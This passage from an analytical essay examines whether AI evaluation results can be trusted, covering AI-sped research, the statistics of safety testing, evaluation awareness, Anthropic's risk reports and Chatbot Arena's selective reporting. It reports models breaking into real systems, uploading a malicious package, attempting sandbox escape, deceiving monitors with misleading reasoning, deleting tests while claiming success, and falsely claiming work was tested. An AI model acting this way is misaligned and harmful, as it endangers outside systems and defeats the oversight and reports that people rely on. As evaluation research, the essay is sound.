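| Time horizons | To November 2026 | Length of checkable test task that models complete half the time | Doubling every 3.6 months |
| Google DeepMind's index | To October 2026 | Pace of improvement in its models | No significant speed-up |
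| Anthropic's index | October 2025 to October 2026 | Pace of improvement in its models | 1.9 times the earlier pace |
| Anthropic staff's own reports | Autumn 2026 | How much faster they think they work | About 12 times |

The trial and the later results disagree mostly because they cover different periods. In its follow-up, METR found that the tools had improved, so a slowdown in early 2025 and a speed-up in 2026 can both be true.

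The twofold and twelvefold figures for Anthropic measure different things. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains how both could be true. Models improve because developers use more computing power for training and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without a faster increase in computing power, researchers would have to improve methods three times as fast, contributing three units instead of one.

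Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI doesn't give them more of it. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress depends on the square root of their product, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up.

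That is close to the staff's twelve, but the match is weaker support than it seems. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower, and the twelve comes from the kind of self-report that was so wrong in METR's trial. People may also mean different things by such a figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier, smaller claim. Read straightforwardly, "4x" means Anthropic would do equally well with no AI if its technical staff could somehow fit four hours of work into every hour. The post's author thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much. But an employee who writes four times as much code may honestly say "4x" without meaning anything so strong.

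The same distinction explains how AI could write most of Google's code without noticeably speeding up its progress. If writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 64% as long as before, so the researcher is about 1.6 times as fast. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns against treating delegated tasks, automated tasks and faster progress as the same thing, and notes that software companies where AI writes nearly all the code have sped up only moderately. In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but it didn't expect overall progress to grow as fast as either.

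Results from tests and from real work are harder to reconcile. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

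Much of this gap comes from the extrapolation. The day before Naam's post, METR had reported measured horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% reliability, and an 80% horizon must be shorter, often by a factor of about ten. The results OpenAI published on 18 November allow a fairer comparison. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on real research, compared with 27 hours on METR's tests.

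A roughly tenfold gap remains. The true gap could be smaller, because the models differed and some of the tasks inside OpenAI may have been impossible. It also depends heavily on the kind of work, since OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a company can hand over jobs of that length.

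There is also a real disagreement about whether Anthropic has crossed one of its own safety thresholds. Cotra says the company's policy applies when AI has plausibly made overall progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that it already has. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle the disagreement, because the interval includes values above and below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

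The results from Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the hardest to reconcile. Anthropic may have gained more from AI than Google, in which case both are correct. But the companies use different internal indexes, and the estimate for Anthropic falls to 1.4 when METR includes everyone's models, so some of the difference may come from the measurements. A reader can reasonably believe that AI is speeding up Anthropic's work on well-specified tasks, but should be much less confident in the factor of two and shouldn't assume the same is true at Google. To find out, someone would have to score both companies' models, including the unreleased ones, on the same tests over the same period.

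## Do safety test results show how a model will behave in use?

To show that a model can do something, such as a two-hour programming task, testers only need to see it succeed a few times. Safety testers often want to show that a model won't do something, such as attack a stranger's computer, and no number of good results can fully establish that. The model also has to behave the same way in the test as in use, and it may not if it can tell that it is being tested.

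### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model does something harmful in a share p of cases. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can rule out failure rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence. But if users send a million similar requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the tester would need three million trials without a failure.

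A test of this size can miss rare failures. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 would produce 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 replies would contain none about 77% of the time, although a million replies would contain about 86.

Tests of agents are often much smaller because each run takes a long time. For its September 2026 assessment of several hacking incidents, Anthropic built a simplified copy of an attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested attacked the simulated site. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. The error bar on that figure, roughly 26% to 52%, matches a sample of 50 runs. If the ordinary models also had 50 runs each, finding no attacks would be compatible with a true attack rate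 of up to 6% for each model.

The trials also have to be independent. A tester who runs 30 prompts 100 times each has 3,000 results but only 30 situations. If the model responds to each prompt nearly the same way every time, the bound is closer to 3/30, or 10%, than to 0.1%.

### Why tests are not a sample of ordinary use

Even if the trials are independent, the bound applies to real use only if the test cases are a random sample of that use. They usually aren't, because companies across the industry deliberately pick difficult prompts, as OpenAI acknowledges. This makes sense, because most ordinary conversations give a model little opportunity to do anything dangerous.

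Estimating how often a model will fail in ordinary use from its score on difficult requests requires knowing how common those requests are. Suppose a model mishandles 20% of difficult requests and 0.01% of all others. If one request in 1,000 is difficult, the overall failure rate is about 0.03%. If one in 100 is difficult, the rate is about 0.21%, or seven times as high, even though the model's score on difficult requests is the same.

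A situation that nobody thought to test is a bigger problem, because it doesn't affect the score however dangerous it is. OpenAI's replays of old conversations partly avoid this because nobody has to think of the cases. But old conversations contain only what people asked of older models, and people tend to give newer models longer and riskier jobs. OpenAI also registered its predictions for 20 unwanted behaviours before a release, to compare them with what happened afterwards.

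Researchers can also study models' real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% of sessions included a severe case of evading monitoring, and around 2% included a severe case of misrepresenting success. In one session, an agent reported converting a set of software tests but had deleted one it couldn't convert.

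With so many sessions, the sampling error on a figure of 2% is only about 0.3 percentage points either way. But the sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own use of coding agents, and other people may use agents differently. This kind of study also comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The worry is that a model will behave well only when it suspects a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement in early December that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Unrealistic data or odd responses from a simulated tool can reveal a test.

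The simplest way to detect this awareness is to read a model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some later experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py", which might have contained the marking rules.

This method misses whatever a model doesn't write down. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an early version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the lower figure was ambiguous. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised as many and written about them less.

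Researchers can also look inside a model for awareness of being tested, using interpretability tools that translate some of its internal activity into words. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator examined each transcript from the company's automated audits, and another model scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools' readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

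This figure matches Apollo's 43% for GPT-5.5 only by coincidence, as Apollo's figure counts what the model wrote. The figure for Mythos 5.2 is also hard to use. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how awareness changed the model's behaviour, including whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

That omission matters because the same two published figures can fit very different behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of audit transcripts, and awareness of the test shapes its choices in 43%. If all the misbehaviour is in the other 57%, the model misbehaves about 8.8% of the time when it isn't reacting to a test. If all of it is in the 43%, the model never misbehaves otherwise. Anthropic could show which case is closer to the truth by publishing the rate of misbehaviour for each group.

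There is evidence that safety tests can make models look either safer or less safe than they are in use. Hobbhahn reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it, so ordinary tests would have made those models look too safe. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra but performed about as well on most alignment tests, which Mowshowitz takes to mean that OpenAI is losing ground on alignment. His conclusion would follow if awareness improves a model's score, but OpenAI found a case where tests made its models look worse.

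### Telling a model what the test is for

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. The tests gave agents long tasks that included warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of what the test was for.

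The researchers then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation did not significantly change the success rate. Naming the correct objective raised it substantially, and naming an incorrect one lowered it.

*AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, an article from the consultancy SEIKOURI, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when the researchers said the test was about respecting warnings, but 18% of the time when they said it was about resisting prompt injection. A model checking for an attacker's hidden instructions may well treat a genuine warning as one of them and ignore it, which would explain much of the 74-point difference.

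An ordinary test wouldn't name either objective, so we shouldn't expect it to produce differences of 74 points. But a model can still guess the objective. Suppose GPT-6.1 Sol always guesses one of these two, and then does as well as if the researchers had named it. It will score about 85% if it guesses correctly 90% of the time, and 55% if it guesses correctly half the time. A developer could therefore raise the score by 30 points by making the purpose of the test more obvious, without changing how the model treats warnings in real use.

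These models behaved better in use than in tests, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the study covers one kind of test, and its conclusion depends on how well the researchers matched test situations with real ones. OpenAI has started to directly track the difference between how models behave in tests and in use.

### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Anthropic published its latest risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". It had rated the risk "very low" in February and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in an April report about Mythos Preview.

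The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates what to expect of the current models before testing them from evidence about the models themselves fairly clearly in its argument about sabotage. The expectations are based on experience with earlier models, what training rewards, and how hard researchers have found it to deliberately create a coherently or subtly misaligned model. The evidence about the current models comes mainly from pre-release tests, in which Anthropic found no dangerous, coherent goals and only limited misbehaviour in particular contexts.

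The most important claim in the August report is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave and doesn't claim they are perfectly aligned, but it argues that a catastrophe would require several other things besides misalignment. It grades its claims with words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Evidence about hidden abilities must come at least partly from tests, and a model that recognised those tests could hold back. Other evidence comes from monitoring, in which a second AI model reads records of Claude's actions and flags anything suspicious.

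Readers can get very different total risks from words like "unlikely." Suppose a catastrophe requires three unlikely things to happen together. If "unlikely" means 10% and the three are independent, the total risk is 0.1%. If it means 25%, the total is about 1.6%, or about sixteen times as high. The total also rises if the three share a cause. If there is a 10% chance that the model has an undetected flaw that would cause all three, the total risk is at least 10%.

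Anthropic says its methods need to improve. In April it disclosed errors that it didn't consider a significant danger at that model's level of ability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. It also expected that it would need to speed up its work on reducing risks to keep them low.

The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure in the August report was about missing safeguards, not misalignment. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons, but for eleven months it didn't run them on its contractors' chats. Even perfect tests of the models wouldn't have revealed this, because the fault was in how the company used the models.

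Bad news of this kind doesn't necessarily make a reader more worried. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found some of the 186-page August document alarming but came away moderately more positive, having already expected mistakes at least as bad and not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. Mowshowitz says this conclusion assumes that the company isn't leaving out the worst.

### What the incidents revealed

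Two weeks before it published the August report, Anthropic disclosed failures that its tests had not predicted. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

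Anthropic had found the three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Greg Casar's office asked whether the company could confirm that there were no others. Anthropic found a fourth in August, among transcripts its first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

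At first Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote that the internet they had reached was a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning.

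Anthropic then showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence, one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly done so only about 1% of the time. Next, the researchers replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at roughly 45%. The model abandoned its original route only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet.

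Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. Anthropic could not have learned this difference between the two models by counting break-ins.

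Anthropic's earlier system cards had described milder forms of the two faults it now identified, biased reasoning and recklessness. But its audits before release did not show that these faults could be this severe. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated.

The monitoring described in the August risk report would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too. When Anthropic ran the monitor on the transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Misleading written reasoning could therefore make both the tests and the monitoring fail, so monitoring is a less independent safeguard against mistakes in the tests than a reader might have assumed.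 However, the filters that Anthropic puts on its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely.

Anthropic then built simulated tasks that models could not complete within the rules. In one, a hacking exercise, it counted runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into someone else's system. In another, it counted attempts to escape a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

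| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did worst of these four models on both tests, which fits its behaviour in the real incident. The ranking of the other three is less clear. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs, yet it did better than the two newest models on the first test and worse than them on the second.

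Anthropic also warns against taking the percentages literally. The AI model running the hacking exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in real use. The whole situation was fake, and whenever a model did something severely harmful, its reasoning described at least part of the situation as fake. We therefore can't infer from these results how often the same model would do harm if it were convinced that everything was real.

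### Were the doubts warranted, or are the numbers impossible to interpret?

The incidents support the view that the doubts exposed by further investigation were warranted all along. Anyone who had relied on Anthropic's audits before July was too confident. Like the tunnel at Yucca Mountain, the September assessment gave readers good reason to be less certain. It also gave developers information they could use. OpenAI reports that when it improved a model's performance on tests based on the company's own real incidents, the model behaved more safely in use. That would be surprising if safety tests measured only how a model reacts to being tested.

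Other results do look almost impossible to interpret. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. It detected these attempts more often than in any other public model it had tested with that setup. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 has a similar problem, and scoring another thousand transcripts the same way wouldn't solve it.

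How much a safety test shows about a model's behavior in use depends largely on whether the researchers compared two conditions. As with benchmarks, a flaw in the test usually distorts a comparison less than it distorts a single score. Anthropic made such a comparison by changing a few lines of a transcript and replaying it, and Hsu and Arnesen did so by changing the stated objective of a test. Anthropic says it has the most confidence in comparisons like these and is more cautious about absolute rates.

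A single percentage is much easier to misread. Before Anthropic published its 33% figure for Mythos 5.1, nobody knew how often the model would do serious harm in real use, and that rate can't be worked out from the figure. But a reader who mistakes 33% for a forecast will probably be further from the truth than one who never saw it.

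## Who decides what is published, and is any of the confusion deliberate?

The company that sells a model usually runs the tests on it and decides which results to publish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. A company in this position could publish only its good results. Economists have an old argument that this shouldn't work, because sensible buyers will assume that unpublished results are bad.

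### Why silence should give a company away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose five companies have run the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Buyers know the five scores but not which company got which, so they value every silent company at the average, 50. The company with 90 therefore publishes. The other four now average 40, so the company with 70 publishes too, and then the one with 50, because the last three average only 30. The company with 30 then publishes so that buyers won't judge it by the last two companies' average of 20. The last company can stay silent, but buyers can work out that it scored 10.

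Economists call this unravelling. If it always happened, laws requiring companies to publish would be unnecessary. But many companies don't publish, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) explains that the argument depends on several assumptions that are often false.

One is that publishing has no downside for the company. If the downside is equivalent to losing 15 points, the company with 30 would end up with 15, so it does better to stay silent and let buyers value it at 20. Two companies now stay silent, and buyers can't tell which is worse. For an AI developer, the downside might be giving away trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.

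Buyers also have to notice the silence and understand it. Suppose half of them assume any silent company is average and value it at 50, while the other half value it at 20. Buyers then value the company that scored 30 at 35 on average if it says nothing, so it gains by staying silent. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants rarely showed customers their hygiene reports until the law required it. Few customers will read Fable's 319-page system card, and even fewer will notice that a test is missing from it.

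The argument also fails when buyers don't know whether a company has a result to hide. Suppose each of the five companies had a 50% chance of having run the test. A silent company might have nothing to report, so buyers would value it at about 41, and companies that scored 10 or 30 would gain by hiding their results. If the chance were 90%, only a company that scored 10 would gain. Readers of system cards often have this problem, because there is no standard list of tests and a missing result may mean that the developer never ran the test.

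Models also do well at some tasks and badly at others, while the argument relies on a single scale of quality. If one developer publishes only coding scores and another only mathematics scores, neither omission is clear evidence of a poor result.

A law that forces companies to publish their findings may also lead them to investigate less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the results. California's SB 53 could have a similar effect, since it leaves the choice of tests to developers.

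### Meta's 27 private entries

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to calculate a score for each model, similar to a chess rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a developer could enter several versions of an unreleased model under other names, see their scores, and publish only the best one.

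The researchers sampled battles between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private entries from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from universities. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that interpret images.

Choosing the best of many entries raises the published score even when all the entries are equally good, because some of them will be lucky. If each score has a standard error of σ and the errors are roughly normal, the expected best score is

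E[best] = μ + cσ

Here μ is the entries' true score, and c grows with the number of entries, from about 0.56 for two to 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. By the formula, if a developer entered 27 identical models with similar margins, its best score would be about 22 points too high on average.

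LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly noted that the two copies' scores were within the expected noise. Two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But a developer who sees both scores can still publish the higher one.

The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer could gain. In the paper's summary of its simulation, testing ten versions adds about 100 points, but in the main text, testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen how much the simulated versions varied, which determines the size of the gain. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would fall to zero as new votes come in.

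Luck explains only part of the gain, though. If the versions really differ, the best of 27 will be a better model by the voters' standards, and new votes won't remove its lead. Singh and colleagues entered two different candidates for the same release, and the candidates scored 1097 and 1059, a slightly larger gap than luck would usually explain. LMArena replied that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

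That reply is fair if the developer then releases that model. But Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please voters, and the site had to add the downloadable version separately. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this in the paper. LMArena denied favouring the large companies. It said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine versions for Cohere since January 2025. Willison complained that LMArena skipped the most interesting point in its first reply, that companies could discard low scores without anyone seeing them.

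The site, now called Arena, has fixed part of the problem. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena treats a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release, which should remove most of the luck. A developer who wants to show a score before release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena now also lists the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though only 47 were officially listed as retired.

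Developers can still test several versions in private, and Arena shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside 400 public ones, so readers know that private testing is common but can't see how the abandoned versions scored.

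### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Outsiders who distrust published scores can run their own tests, but in June 2026 Anthropic released a model that could have misled them too. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. If someone asked Fable for help with hacking or biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and the user would see a notice. If someone asked about building frontier language models, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user.

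Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the system card's original description. Anthropic planned to use methods such as altering the user's prompt or steering the model's internal activity. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic disclosed the policy in the card but left it out of the launch post. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the launch post listed the areas its filters covered and promised that users would be told whenever one triggered. Someone who read only the launch post would have wrongly concluded that Fable always told users when it held back.

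*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the uproar the policy caused among AI researchers. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was sabotaging other people's frontier research while using its best model for its own. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* adds that the policy plausibly conflicted with Anthropic's own constitution for Claude, under which Claude should be open about any way it isn't helping fully.

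The policy also meant that if Fable failed a task, evaluators couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill or Anthropic had held it back. The figure of 0.03% understates this problem, because the hidden limits applied to building language models, and a test of that skill could consist almost entirely of affected requests. It is one of the skills outsiders most want to measure, because they want to know how much AI is speeding up AI research. Repeating the test wouldn't have helped, since every run could have had the same fault.

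Anthropic reversed the policy about a day after the release. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces its explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to find ways around it, so making one robust takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, or developers using the model in their own software would receive a reason for the refusal. On 11 June Anthropic rewrote the system card and noted the change in the changelog.

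The explanation is plausible but incomplete. One question raised in the LessWrong post is why Anthropic didn't also hide its safeguards for hacking and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous, if hidden ones are harder to beat. Users also can't report false alarms they don't know about, according to the post. One commenter later saw a message that they had been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a research paper. They said the work was so good that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without the message.

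Visible blocks complicate testing too, but evaluators can measure their effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two scores for Fable on GPQA Diamond. Fable scored 93.18%, ranking second, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, and 55.56%, ranking 94th, when every refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score.

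Neither score measures what the model could do without its filters, but readers can choose the one that fits their purpose. The lower score is more relevant to a biologist who can't use Opus as a fallback. If the blocks had been hidden, Vals AI would have had only one score and couldn't have worked out how much of the shortfall was due to Anthropic's limits.

### How AI developers compare with the cigarette companies

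Anthropic deliberately kept some users from knowing when it was limiting Fable. It said it did this to protect a safeguard and release the model sooner. The cigarette companies, by contrast, wanted to keep the public unsure whether their product was dangerous.

Galison and Proctor report in *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda* that the cigarette companies' research council supported more than 7,000 papers, and that scholars it funded won at least ten Nobel Prizes. The council generally let them publish whatever they found, because it had already chosen questions that posed little threat to cigarettes. The bias is visible only in the papers as a whole and in secret documents that called the council a "front" and a "shield".

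AI developers also choose their own questions, but they test for some of the worst harms people accuse them of risking. Anthropic's card for Fable and Mythos 5 covers whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The company concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The equivalent for a cigarette company would have been to publish its own studies of whether smokers died younger.

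A finding that a model is dangerously capable can partly serve the company's interest, because it also advertises how powerful the model is. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that Anthropic's hidden limits greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Evidence that a model is unreliable has less advertising value, although a reputation for honesty has some commercial value. The same card describes Mythos 5 telling its users that it had tested some work from end to end when it hadn't, and trying to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 had, in rare cases, worked around safety filters during internal use.

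The two industries also use uncertainty differently. The cigarette companies called for more research as a reason to delay action. Anthropic says it can't be fully confident that Mythos 5 could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, but applies the safeguards as though it could. OpenAI likewise treated a Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability as possible before it had settled the question.

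Anthropic released Fable despite its doubt about novel weapons, though it added filters that restrict biology research. Because it was also uncertain about the risk of speeding up other companies' AI work, it limited what those companies could do with Fable, which also suited it commercially. Readers should be more suspicious when a company treats uncertainty as a reason to act only where acting helps the company.

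### What would show that the confusion is deliberate?

The clearest evidence of deliberate confusion would be an internal document in which a developer says it wants people to be unsure about a danger, like Brown & Williamson's memo about doubt. No such document from an AI developer seems to be public. But the tobacco memos stayed secret for decades, so the lack of one isn't strong evidence of innocence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some developer is running a campaign to create doubt, and a 10% chance that proof would be public by now if it were. The lack of proof lowers the reader's estimate only to about 18%.

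Outsiders could also compare everything a company measured with what it published. If the unpublished results were consistently worse, the company was probably choosing the better ones to publish. If the company kept publishing a reassuring figure that its staff knew was wrong, that would be good evidence of deceit.

By this standard, there is good evidence of selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, although we would need the missing scores to know how much it mattered. There is much less evidence that anyone meant to cause confusion. Meta presumably wanted a high rank so that readers would be confident its model was good. Selective reporting like this makes readers too sure of one company's results, and they become confused when they compare several companies that each seem to be in the lead.

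Knowing the motive wouldn't settle whether the results are any good. De Melo-Martín (2023), in *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them*, argues that bad faith is an unreliable way to identify research that produces ignorance. The sugar industry paid for studies linking dietary fat to heart disease, and these were arguably sound even though they drew attention away from sugar. De Melo-Martín adds that a useful criterion would have to work early enough to prevent harm, whereas the tobacco companies' motives became known from their documents mostly after the damage was done. A reader judging a system card today would learn more from checking which results are missing than from guessing the company's intentions.

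### What nobody measures because it costs too much

Much of what is missing from system cards may be missing through what Proctor calls selective choice, without anyone planning to hide it. A computer can run and mark a coding test overnight, but finding out whether a model helps people do dangerous or difficult work takes experts, who are scarce.

The Fable and Mythos 5 card shows how lopsided the result can be. It has more than 50 pages on capability benchmarks, most of which need little human labour. Anthropic's trial on novel chemical agents used seven chemists with access to the model and three with only the internet. The danger of publishing some of the details doesn't explain why the groups were so small.

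In another exercise, six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an AI expert to protect crops against an engineered disease. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. Two of the three non-specialist teams did better than all three specialist teams, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the advantage of specialist knowledge. Anthropic called the exercise the strongest single sign that the model might be able to replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons.

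If specialists and non-specialists did equally well with the model, non-specialists would take the top two places by luck one time in five. The result is therefore compatible with Anthropic's reading, but six teams are far too few to rule out a real advantage for specialists. Recruiting sixty such teams would be slow and expensive, which is enough to explain the remaining uncertainty without anyone having suppressed a larger study.

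But cost can't explain every gap. Developers already have their models' answers to each benchmark question, which readers need to judge whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. Anthropic has the transcripts and scores needed to show whether Mythos 5.2 misbehaved more or less often when it was reacting to a test. Meta knows how its other Llama 4 entries scored on Chatbot Arena. Publishing this data would cost little compared with running the tests, although developers might fear that rivals or critics would misuse it.

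The companies may not have thought anyone wanted the figures. But readers know that they have the results or could easily calculate them, so a company that doesn't publish them can't be mistaken for one that never ran the test. The argument from 1981 works much better here, and a reader who asks for such a result and gets no answer has some reason to suspect it is unflattering.

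## Do published results change what people believe and do?

A published result can change a forecaster's mind within weeks, but outsiders can rarely trace a company's or government's actions to one. Forecasters are the easiest readers to study because they write down a numerical forecast before the result appears, and anyone can check it afterwards.

### Forecasters who were too slow

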